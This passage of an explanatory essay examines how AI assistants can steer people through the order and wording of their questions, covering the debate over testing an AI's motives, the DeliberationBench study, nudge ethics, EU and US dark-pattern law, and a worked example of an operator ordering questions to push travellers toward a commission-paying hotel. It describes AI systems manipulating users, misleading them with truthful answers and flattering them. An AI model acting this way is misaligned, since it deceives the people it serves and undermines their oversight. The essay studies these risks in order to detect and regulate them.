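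The timing of the judgment also matters because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person would be glad afterwards to have been brainwashed. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month.

### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

Paul Christiano proposed a more direct test in 2018, in the comments on Armstrong's post about the valet. The user asks the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it says it wants the user to believe some claim, the user can object, and an AI that is trying to be helpful will stop. If it gives a misleading answer, the user can ask related questions and check for inconsistencies. To keep its answers consistent, the AI would have to construct an elaborate set of lies. Christiano liked the test because it replaces a blurry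 distinction with a clear one, between an AI that behaves as it should and an AI that is working hard to deceive.

Wei Dai replied with the example of a completely honest AI. It tells the user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, they probably ought to value X, and offers to present the most important arguments on both sides. But it gives some kinds of argument too much weight and others too little. It also works hard to make its arguments easy to understand, which makes them very convincing. The user can get honest answers to any number of questions and still end up with a mistaken value. Wei Dai thought the same could happen with factual beliefs or plans.

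Christiano accepted much of this. He wanted an AI that tries to help people in the way they want, and did not expect it to remove the risk of moral error, which people also face when they think alone. Wei Dai answered that small errors in how the AI influences someone's values could compound. He also pointed out that users may have little idea how they want their values to develop, so the outcome may depend largely on what the AI happens to do. Christiano agreed that these were open problems, but considered them less urgent than making sure the AI is trying to help.

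Armstrong doubted that even the test of motives would work, because a truthful answer can mislead. If asked what it is trying to achieve, a manipulative valet could reply that it wants to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming requires. The assistant with no aim would pass the test honestly, but the one with the optimised question could also pass by saying that it is trying to find out which supplier the manager wants. It might not know why training favoured that order.

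### Comparing an AI's influence with public deliberation

When motives are hard to establish, researchers can look at how people's views change and ask whether a trustworthy process would have changed them in the same way. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that process. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. The polls are a practical substitute for idealised reflection because they show what some real people concluded under fairly good conditions.

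*DeliberationBench* took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. It then recruited 4,088 other Americans to each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters discussed a topic from the polls, such as taxes or voting rules, and the rest discussed travel. The models had no instruction to persuade, and those discussing policy were told only not to reveal their name or maker.

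About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. This association was statistically significant for American political issues (p = 0.02) and proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01), but the travel group showed no sign of it. The six models had very similar effects.

Conversations with the models did not bring people closer together, as the polls had:

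| Change after taking part, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Conversations with models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Spread of views on American political issues | −0.13 | +0.11 |

The increase in spread did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered their users, whereas people in a poll meet others who disagree with them, but they did not test this.

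The results give some reassurance that these models did not push people in a wholly different direction from careful discussion. They are weaker evidence about any one conversation, because a model could mislead half its users in one direction and half in the other without changing the average. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, also warn that a model might move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by giving only one side. They therefore do not want developers to train models to match the polls. They would treat a missing or negative association as a cause for concern, but would not consider a perfect one ideal.

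The standard has its own weaknesses. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, so whoever runs a poll also has some power to set the agenda. Participants in another random sample might have changed their minds differently. A model could score badly because it gave people better information than the poll did. More than half of the proposals were about chatbots, and all the participants were American.

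The main obstacle to using deliberative polls to judge an assistant that consults its principal is that none exists for a decision as specific as whether one firm should change supplier. For decisions that many of its customers face, a company could still try something similar. It could give one group of managers the full facts and time to discuss them, have its assistant question another group, and compare what the two groups choose. The comparison would capture the effect of the assistant's habits as well as its aims, because it doesn't require knowing why the assistant asked its questions the way it did.

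## Nudge ethics and the test of public disclosure

A comparison with public deliberation can reveal an assistant's bad influence only after it has occurred, so designers also need a rule they can apply beforehand. Writers on public policy have looked for such a rule since governments began to use nudges. The one they discuss most permits an influence only if the designer could openly defend it to the people it affects.

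### Why some design is unavoidable

People in a cafeteria tend to take the food they reach first. The manager can put fruit first for their health, put cake first for profit, or choose the order at random, but some food has to come first. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue from such cases that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided", because people's preferences are often ill-formed and defaults, framing and starting points inevitably influence their choices. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they call opposition to all nudging a "literal non-starter". They think designers should steer people towards what those people would themselves judge to be better, while leaving them free to choose something else.

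If customers' choices depend on the order in which options are presented, the manager cannot just give them whatever they would choose on their own. An assistant that asks about two suppliers also has to mention one of them first. Anyone who objects to its order has to say which order would be better.

### Objections to deliberate steering

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, accept that every setting influences people but reserve the word "nudge" for deliberate attempts to do so. They argue that the inevitability of influence doesn't justify deliberate influence, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't justify killing anyone. A manager who decides where to put food by drawing lots and one who arranges it to change people's diets both affect what customers eat, but only the second has an aim to justify.

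Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a similar objection in a 2010 passage that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* Even if people would have chosen just as badly without help, they wrote, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They grant that people who try to persuade by argument often succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority, but think that a huge difference in aim and attitude remains.

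On this view, an assistant that mentions the current supplier first out of habit is not nudging anyone. Its developer's position changes once a test shows that this order produces more renewals, because the developer then knows what will happen if it keeps the order, reverses it or varies it at random.

Thaler and Sunstein also stress that people can always reject a nudge. Hansen and Jespersen find this inconsistent with the case for nudging, which is that people often fail to act on their considered preferences. A designer therefore cannot assume that the same people will resist a nudge whenever it conflicts with those preferences. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish the ability to resist a nudge from the ability to see it. For example, a manager who firmly wants a new supplier may choose one without noticing that the assistant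 mentioned renewal first, but the ability to resist is little help to a manager who has not made up her mind.

The standard of what people would themselves judge to be better also has a weakness. Hausman argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) that it assumes a stable ranking of options, which people often lack.

### The publicity principle and its stricter versions

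Thaler and Sunstein limit nudging with a principle they take from the philosopher John Rawls. A government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. They argue that a government that hides such a policy risks embarrassment if the public finds out, and that one that could not defend its policy publicly disrespects its citizens by treating them as tools. They recommend the principle to private companies as well.

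The principle separates the pension default from the optimised question in the previous section. A company can readily say, "We selected 8% because most people would otherwise save too little." It would struggle to defend "We ask about disruption first because more managers then renew, and renewals raise our assistant's score." But it could openly admit that its assistant mentions the current supplier first out of habit, even if the habit changes just as many answers.

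Subliminal advertising is a harder case. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, imagines a government that fights obesity by splicing images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. The government could announce this in advance and defend it on health grounds. Thaler and Sunstein would still object, because nobody can monitor an invisible influence.

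Bovens explains the difference by distinguishing between announcing a type of influence (type interference transparency) and making each instance of it visible (token interference transparency). A cafeteria could put up a billboard beside the food explaining why the salad comes first, but Bovens expects this would weaken the effect, because such techniques "work best in the dark". He therefore requires only that a watchful person could recognise each instance and the intention behind it. This protects people who never agreed to be nudged and guards against abuse, since a government with permission to use subliminal images could add advertisements for itself before an election.

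Suppose a company's assistant mentions renewal first in order to win renewals. The standards would require different things of the company:

| Standard | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Publicity principle | Be able and willing to defend the practice in public |
| Type transparency | Announce that its assistant uses the order of options to influence choices |
| Token transparency in principle | Make sure a watchful manager could recognise the influence and its purpose |
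| Actual token transparency | Say beside each question why renewal comes first |

Token transparency in principle is harder to achieve here than in a cafeteria. A customer who sees salad at eye level and cake in a corner can guess why they were placed there, but a manager who reads "renew or switch" can't tell whether the order was meant to influence the answer, because one of the words had to come first.

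Hansen and Jespersen think the publicity principle is too weak, since a thoroughly paternalistic government could satisfy it. But a ban on every influence people cannot see would also rule out smaller plates in a cafeteria, and the stripes on a Chicago road that make drivers feel they are speeding up before a dangerous bend. They propose sorting nudges by whether the person can work out the intention and the method from the nudge itself, and by whether the nudge works through reflective thinking or only through automatic behaviour.

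| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Works through reflective thinking | "Look right" painted on London streets | Wording the risks of a medical treatment to favour one choice |
| Works through automatic behaviour | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Smaller plates that make people eat less |

They call the top right cell "manipulation of choice", and it covers most of an assistant's power over wording. The user thinks about the answer, but starts from premises the assistant selected. In *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics*, Hansen adds that people should also be able to tell who is behind a nudge. With an assistant, that could be the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it, or nobody.

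### Telling people about the default

Researchers have tested Bovens's claim that nudges work best in the dark, mostly with defaults. In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. For five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes, one version of the form had comfort preselected and the other had prolonging life. Some participants learned about the defaults before they began. The rest learned afterwards, then filled in a new form with nothing preselected.

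| When people chose | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, prolong default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Again, after learning about the defaults | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The gap was about two fifths smaller among participants who had the warning, but it remained. The warning also told them that others had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to read their own as advice. This may explain part of the reduction. Among these participants, the default's effect was statistically significant for the average of the five treatments but for only one treatment individually. When asked more broadly whether they preferred comfort or a longer life, about 80% chose comfort whatever the default, presumably because they already had a firm view.

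In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar found no sign that disclosure weakened defaults. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate at a university, either with or without whipped cream by default. Without disclosure, 100% took cream when it was the default and 6% when it was not. When a sign explained the default and its purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%. Across their other early experiments, defaults had an effect of d = 1.29 with disclosure and 1.16 without, a difference that was not significant.

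In one of these experiments, people imagined renting a flat from a landlord who wanted them to take energy-saving upgrades. They chose an average of 11.2 upgrades when these came by default and 5.5 when they had to add them. The default worked equally well whether the landlord wanted to help the environment or openly wanted a tax break. Explaining the default before people chose did not reduce his influence, and they rated his conduct as more ethical than when he explained it afterwards (4.98 compared with 4.42 on a seven-point scale).

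Steffel and colleagues argue that people don't know how to correct for a default. The default leads them to think of reasons for keeping it, and a warning doesn't supply reasons for changing it. In another of their experiments, people who learned what the landlord wanted chose fewer luxury upgrades, an average of 4.9 instead of 6.1. The disclosure made them warier of the landlord, but it reduced upgrades equally under both defaults, so the choice of default still had the same effect.

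In an experiment with real money, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues set a default that nudged participants to give €8 of a €10 fee to climate protection. They concluded that a default can be transparent and still work, though in their working paper they call the findings "somewhat inconclusive" for disclosure that described the default's likely influence on behaviour.

Michaelsen (2024) reviewed this research in *Transparency and nudging* and found that disclosure almost never made a nudge less effective. In one exception, the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50%. Most of the studies examined only defaults. The study closest to an assistant's choice of order listed products by their carbon footprint to encourage greener shopping, and disclosing this made no difference.

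The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. In several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the nudge. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed a preselected option unaided, and almost 60% did when a message pointed it out. The studies therefore show the effect of telling people about a nudge, not the effect of their understanding it. The stakes were also usually low. The researcher often set the default, and participants may have gone along with it to be helpful.

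Loewenstein and colleagues see their result as good news for policymakers, who could disclose defaults and keep most of their benefit. It is less welcome to anyone who hoped disclosure would protect people. Because defaults mostly keep working when disclosed, a company can pass the publicity test while its users remain nearly as easy to steer as before. Passing shows only that the company can defend its influence. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment also left most of the steering in place.

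Disclosure can still be useful afterwards. People who know about an influence can complain, change provider or campaign for a different rule. Steffel's participants were less willing to deal with the landlord again when he explained the default only after they had chosen.

### When each person gets a different question

Cafeteria customers all see the same counter, so one observant customer can complain on behalf of everyone. In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for influence that lacks this safeguard because software continually adjusts the choices each person sees, using data about that person and many others. Yeung doubted that notice and consent could make such influence legitimate.

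A company whose assistant words each question for the individual user could truthfully announce, "Our assistant adapts its questions to you." This would be type transparency, much like announcing the use of subliminal images. The user would not learn which other wordings the assistant had considered, or whether it chose this one because it was clear or because she would say yes to it.

Overall figures may not reveal the influence either. Suppose the assistant asks half of all managers about price first and the other half about disruption first. The company's published figures would look balanced. But if the assistant correctly predicted which order would lead each manager to renew, and used that order, it influenced every manager whom the order could sway. To detect this, an auditor would have to assign the order at random and compare the results. Schmidt, in *Power to Nudge*, describes critics'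 concern that inconspicuous government nudges are hard to bring under individual and democratic control. Tailoring makes this harder because each citizen may see a different nudge.

Tailoring can also answer an old complaint about nudges, that one default cannot suit everybody. In 2024 Sunstein argued for "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose when they lack information or are prone to bias. He wanted people to keep a lot of freedom because they care about different things. He also warned that self-interested companies could use such systems to exploit people's biases, and that the AI might be biased too.

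The pension assistant might preselect 4% for an employee with expensive debts and 12% for a colleague who started saving late. If it tells them why, each has a reason to accept the figure or correct it. If an assistant told the manager, "I mentioned disruption first because people with your history renew more often when I do," the explanation would be just as personal and might be just as true, but it would give the manager no reason to renew. A company could apply the publicity test to tailored questions by checking whether the explanation for each one would help the user decide. However, the company may not know the explanation if the assistant learned its wording in training.

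### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Anthropic also forbids Claude from deliberately creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements.

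This rule resembles the publicity principle, but the model applies it to its own conduct in a single conversation, whereas Thaler and Sunstein had in mind institutions that answer to the public. The rule can therefore cover a question tailored to one user that never becomes policy. But no outsider hears the model defend its influence, and the model might be comfortable with an influence that its user would resent. Anthropic treats discomfort with disclosing an influence as a warning sign, but does not say that an influence is acceptable whenever Claude would be willing to disclose it.

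OpenAI has put more weight on the model's aims. The February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said that an assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of steering included concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints, and an assistant can do both while asking a question. OpenAI has since revised the document.

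Rules about agendas and comfort work best when the model is aware of its influence. A model that mentions the current supplier first out of habit has no agenda and is unaware of any influence it could be uncomfortable about.

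## Laws against manipulative interfaces

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a website that falsely claims a product is almost sold out. EU member governments treat the term as another name for "deceptive or manipulative interface design" in the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026).

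Some dark patterns need no buttons or screens, so an assistant can use them in conversation:

- A confusing question: the assistant asks, "Do you not want to opt out of the upgrade?" Someone who doesn't want the upgrade can't easily tell whether to say yes or no.
- Repeated asking after a refusal: the user declines travel insurance, and the assistant offers it again when they pick a seat and once more before they pay.
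- Unequal prominence: the assistant describes the expensive room in four sentences and mentions the cheaper one in half a sentence at the end.

An investigator could find all of these by reading a single transcript, but would find it much harder to fault a series of clear, truthful questions whose order decides the result.

### Three questions and a sponsored hotel

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a hotel. Eight hotels charge the same price, and past guests have scored them out of ten:

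| | Small, with breakfast | Small, no breakfast | Large, with breakfast | Large, no breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 7 (sponsored) | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| By the river | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

The assistant asks whether the traveller prefers the centre or the river, a small hotel or a large one, and breakfast or no breakfast. As in Banchio's model, it truthfully gives the average score of each group of remaining hotels, and the traveller picks the group with the higher average. The small central hotel with breakfast pays the assistant's operator a commission for each booking.

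If the assistant asks about location first, the centre wins by 6 to 5.75. Small hotels then beat large ones by 6.5 to 5.5, and breakfast wins by 7 to 6, so the traveller ends up at the sponsored hotel. If it asks about size first, large hotels win by 7 to 4.75, the river then wins by 8.5 to 5.5, and the traveller ends up at the hotel that scored 9. Of the six possible orders, the three that put location before size lead to the sponsored hotel, and the other three lead to the best one. The operator has the assistant ask about location first because of the commission.

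### European rules already in force

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A regulator would first have to show that the assistant is part of an online platform. Even then, Article 25 probably doesn't cover steering a consumer towards a sponsored hotel, because that looks like a commercial practice covered by the directive.

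The 2005 directive itself is more promising. It covers misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale, and it binds companies outside the EU that target EU consumers. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net".

The concealed commission would be easiest to challenge under the directive. A regulator could argue that the traveller needed to know about the payment to judge the recommendation, and that leaving it out was a misleading omission. If the operator disclosed the commission, the regulator could object only to the order of the questions, and would have to explain how the assistant misled or pressured a traveller who received accurate figures and freely answered every question.

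The directive also protects only consumers. A manager who asks an assistant to help choose a supplier for her firm is not buying as a consumer, so the directive would not protect her even if the supplier had paid for the recommendation.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems. A regulator would have to establish a manipulative technique, a material distortion of the person's behaviour, and significant harm. The hotel case might satisfy the first two requirements, because the operator chose the order for its effect and the traveller booked a different hotel as a result. Significant harm would be much harder to establish, because the traveller paid the same price and got a hotel that scored 7 instead of 9. The same method could cause far more harm if the assistant were helping someone choose a loan or a medical treatment.

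The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July this year, amended the EU's AI Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), it revised the compliance deadlines and some obligations, and the Act's transparency obligations now apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

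### American rules

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Zac and Gal argue that assistants strain consumer protection law because traditional doctrine focuses on false claims, omissions or recognisable advertising, and an assistant can steer people without any of these. In their shopping experiment, people who used a chatbot spent more without getting better-rated products, and did not notice any manipulation. Regulators could cite such results as evidence that steering costs consumers money, but they would still have to show that a particular company's conduct was unfair or deceptive.

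The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, investigated whether Google biased its search results. It closed the case in 2013 without finding that the way Google ranked or presented results broke the law. Srinivasan notes on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that the FTC also declined to impose a general duty of neutrality on search engines. In 2022 the FTC adopted a broader reading of Section 5, which covers coercive or deceptive conduct that tends to harm competition. Because this reading concerns harm to competition, it could help a rival hotel more than the traveller.

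California's privacy rules instead void consent that a company obtained through dark patterns. They concern permission to use personal data, so they don't apply to the choice of hotel. But if the assistant also kept asking to share the traveller's booking history with advertisers until the traveller gave in, the operator could lose that permission, though the booking would stand.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

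The European Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. It would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter of rules for digital markets. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*).

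Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. It closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but is not limited to platforms. It would cover booking sites, for example, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The word "likely" suggests that a regulator would not have to find a traveller whom the assistant had actually misled.

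The list of practices that would be illegal in all circumstances has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Two of these are presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making a highlighted option look like the only one. An assistant could do either in a sentence, for example by offering the reply "No, I'd rather risk a bad night's sleep." The three hotel questions do neither. The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without new legislation. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this power. But the hotel operator's method would be hard to describe in such a list, because nothing is wrong with asking about location first.

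The proposal gives less protection against influence tailored to a person's weaknesses. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general but, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the proposal's article on personalised advertising omits it. The article prohibits advertising based on profiling only where the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or where the trader uses sensitive data, such as health information.

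### Agents that can buy

Article 26 of the proposal comes closest to the hotel case. It applies to software that can make contracts for a consumer without human intervention. When people first use such an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes
- confirm only some contracts, based on criteria they set, such as a maximum price
- let the agent make contracts without confirmation.

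The person could change the setting at any time. But if the agent's provider were paid for proposing a contract, or had a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever setting the person chose. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm William Fry, compares this to a duty of loyalty, an agent's obligation to put its principal first. An agent could act alone within its instructions if it were funded by subscriptions, but would have to ask each time it proposed a contract that earned its provider a commission.

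This would make a regulator's work far easier. If the hotel assistant can book rooms, the regulator would have to prove only that the operator received a commission and that the assistant failed to disclose it or to obtain confirmation. It would not have to analyse the order of the questions, work out why the assistant chose it, or measure the harm. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, says in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates AI buying agents, so the proposal would close a gap.

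Article 26 does not cover an assistant that recommends the hotel and provides a link but cannot make the booking. The traveller would have to rely on Article 10 and on the rules carried over from the directive. Dolejš notes that an agent that can make bookings remains covered even if the user approves each one, so an operator could not avoid Article 26 by adding an approval button.

A more serious weakness is that the remedy is another question. Before the traveller confirms, the assistant has to give the hotel's name and price and disclose the commission. It does not have to mention the riverside hotel that scored 9, so the traveller sees a fair price for a decent hotel and has no particular reason to refuse. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment had the same weakness. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal more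 broadly for leaving too much responsibility with users.

The agent's provider can also decide how to word the choice of setting. Asking "Would you like me to save you time by handling bookings myself?" would probably persuade more people to give up confirmation than showing a plain list of the three settings. Article 29 might prevent this, since it prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal as a whole would protect people who use AI agents.

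None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text. It would apply 12 months after it enters into force and, under the current timetable, be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. A separate proposal from September, the EU KIDS Act, would require safeguards against chatbots that are likely to make children emotionally dependent on them, but Morrison Foerster does not expect its adoption before 2028.

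### Proving why the assistant asked in that order

If the operator disclosed its commission, a regulator would have to build a case from the questions themselves. One transcript would be of little use, because the hotel assistant's wording is neutral. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative framing in shopping conversations with moderate accuracy, but those conversations contained sales language, such as a suggestion to "invest just a bit more" in a black T-shirt.

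The regulator would learn more by comparing many conversations. Suppose the assistant asks about location before size in 95% of conversations when the small central hotel pays, but in only 50% when no hotel does. The questions are the same in both periods, so the difference would be strong evidence that the commission determined the order. A regulator with access to the system could test this by changing which hotel pays. If the assistant started asking about size first as soon as the large riverside hotel became the sponsor, the operator would struggle to argue that location is the natural first question.

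The regulator would also have to show that the order of the questions affected bookings. It could ask similar travellers the questions in a random order and count how many booked each hotel. In the example, the sponsored hotel would get half the bookings under a random order and all of them under the operator's order. Real travellers would not follow the averages so closely, so the difference would be smaller.

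The case is harder when the order of the questions came from training and the company's records contain no decision to steer anyone. The text of Article 10 would help, because it depends on how an interface is likely to affect consumers and doesn't mention intention. But a broad reading would also cover an assistant that earns no commission and just happens to ask about location first, since its users would end up at the same hotel.

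### Neutrality or loyalty

Some writers want the law to place broader duties on assistants. Srinivasan proposes four-part "assistant neutrality". Phone and browser makers could not tie the button or wake word that starts an assistant to a single company's product, and users could easily switch assistants. Assistants would disclose the sources behind their answers. Competitors could license search indexes and important datasets on fair terms. Independent overseers would publish a few figures, such as how often answers name their sources.

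Srinivasan avoids telling companies how to rank results or design pages. This makes the proposal easier to enforce, but the proposal would do little for the traveller. The hotel assistant could link to the source of every guest score and still ask about location first. Being able to switch assistants helps only people who have some reason to think the first one served them badly.

A duty to ask questions in a neutral order would face the objection that no such order exists. In the hotel example, every order favours one of two hotels. Even alphabetical order, which seems impartial, leads to the sponsored hotel because it puts breakfast first, then location, then size. A random order gives the two hotels equal chances even though one scored 7 and the other scored 9.

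Zac and Gal think lawmakers should seriously consider a different duty, modelled on those of fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act in another person's interests. A loyal assistant would ask about size first, rather than use a neutral order, because that leads the traveller to the better hotel. This works in the example because the guest scores show which hotel is better. But an assistant that asks questions to find out what someone wants doesn't yet know which result is best, so it can't choose the order that leads there.

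A narrower rule could avoid both problems by prohibiting operators from basing the order of questions on who pays. A regulator could enforce it by comparing paid and unpaid periods, without deciding which order is neutral or which hotel is best. An operator could still ask everyone about location first if it did so whichever hotel was paying. The small central hotel would then get the same bookings without paying.

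## Ways of asking that limit the asker's influence

Even if a law stops companies from selling the order of an assistant's questions, the assistant still has to choose an order. Designers can try to limit the influence this gives it by having it ask the same thing in several ways, or by letting the principal or a second asker write some of the questions.

### The same question in four versions

To guard against the effects of wording and order, an assistant can ask a question in several wordings, shuffle the options each time, and act only where the answers agree. Where they differ, it tells the principal and lets them decide.

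Suppose a manager can renew a contract, hire a new supplier or move the work in-house. The assistant gives her the same facts about price and disruption in four versions, and she ranks the options each time:

| Version | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices first, as money spent | New supplier | In-house | Renewal |
| Prices first, as money saved | New supplier | In-house | Renewal |
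| Disruption first, as working days lost | Renewal | New supplier | In-house |
| Disruption first, as working days kept | Renewal | New supplier | In-house |

She always ranks the new supplier above moving in-house, so the assistant can drop the in-house option, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule allows. It cannot choose between renewal and the new supplier, because each came first twice. But it has learned that her answer depends on whether she reads about price or disruption first, so it can tell her this and let her weigh price against disruption.

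Agreement means little if it could easily happen by chance. Someone who picks at random from three options will make the same first choice in all four versions about 4% of the time, but with two options and two versions the figure is 50%. A manager also remembers her earlier answers and may repeat them, so the assistant would do better to spread the versions out over time.

The versions should vary the type of answer as well as the wording. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment in which 48% of 104 people picked an option when they were asked to choose, but only 12% of 170 people favoured it in a matching task, which asks for the value that would make two options equally good. The paper treats such conflicts as a sign that people may have no clear preference between the options.

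### Who chooses the versions

An assistant could average the answers instead of requiring them to agree. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measures language models' preferences, varies the order of two options and combines the results into a probability of choosing each. This produces a number even when the answers conflict.

If the manager's assistant gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the new supplier gets 6 points, renewal 4 and in-house 2. The new supplier wins, although it only ties with renewal when the assistant compares the two directly. It leads because the in-house option takes second place from renewal in two versions. The in-house option therefore works like a decoy, even though it hasn't affected the manager's thinking.

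The result also depends on which versions the assistant uses. If it replaced the second version with another that put disruption first, renewal would win by 6 points to 5. If all four versions put prices first, the manager would choose the new supplier every time, and the assistant would act on her answers even under the strict rule. An assistant that favoured the new supplier could produce this agreement by keeping prices first and changing only trivial details between versions.

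Someone therefore has to choose the versions of the question and the rule for combining the answers. Asking the manager to choose them raises the same problem again, because somebody has to word that question too. A designer can reduce the problem by fixing the versions for a whole class of decisions before anyone knows which option the wording will favour. The designer can also include wording changes that have shifted answers in experiments, such as describing outcomes as gains or as losses, and asking which option to choose or which to reject.

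### What agreement reveals

A company with many users can ask each of them once, using a randomly chosen version of the question. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. The share of customers who give permission is 40% when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out.

Suppose the default only pulls people towards itself. The 40% who opted in would then have given permission under either policy, and the 35% who opted out would have refused under either. Of these consistent customers, 53% want to share their data. The other 25% of customers follow the default, and their choices alone do not show what they want, so the share of all customers who prefer to give permission could be between 40% and 65%.

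Ignoring the customers who follow the default could lead to wrong conclusions about what customers prefer overall. In a study of pension plan enrolment, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more influenced by the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling. The preferences of employees who would choose the same option whatever the default were therefore a poor guide to what the rest preferred.

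If a frame can push people in different directions, an answer that wins a majority under every wording may still be misleading. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 say yes only to the first wording, 40 say yes only to the second, and 20 always say no. Each wording gets 60 noes, but as many as 80 people may want to say yes.

People can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Goldin and Reck assume that people who answer the same way in every frame choose what they prefer, but note that this assumption fails if people make the same mistake each time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating questions cannot detect when people understand a word differently. For example, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

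Asking everything four times would also exhaust most users, and an assistant might have to go back to them about many conflicting answers. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets and found that the same annotator's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in one and 36% in the other, although some of those items differed in meaning. They suggest repeating only a small subset of items. An assistant could ask several versions of a question only when a mistake would be serious.

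### Both descriptions at once

Putting both descriptions in one question takes less of the user's time. In *Evaluating framing effects*, Druckman (2001) gave some people the disease problem in terms of survival, some in terms of deaths, and some in both forms. He proposed using the answers to the combined form as a baseline for what people prefer when neither frame influences them.

Earlier experiments usually found that complete descriptions removed the framing effect, but many had fewer than 100 participants in the relevant groups. In DeKay's much larger experiment, some of the effect remained, whether the sure option or the gamble came first.

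The effect may have remained partly because the complete descriptions still had a frame. In the disease problem, one description would say that 200 people are saved and 400 are not saved, and the other that 200 do not die and 400 die. In the model that best accounted for the remaining effect, "400 people are not saved" is milder than "no people are saved". An assistant could avoid these negatives by saying that 200 people will live and 400 will die, which neither of DeKay's versions did.

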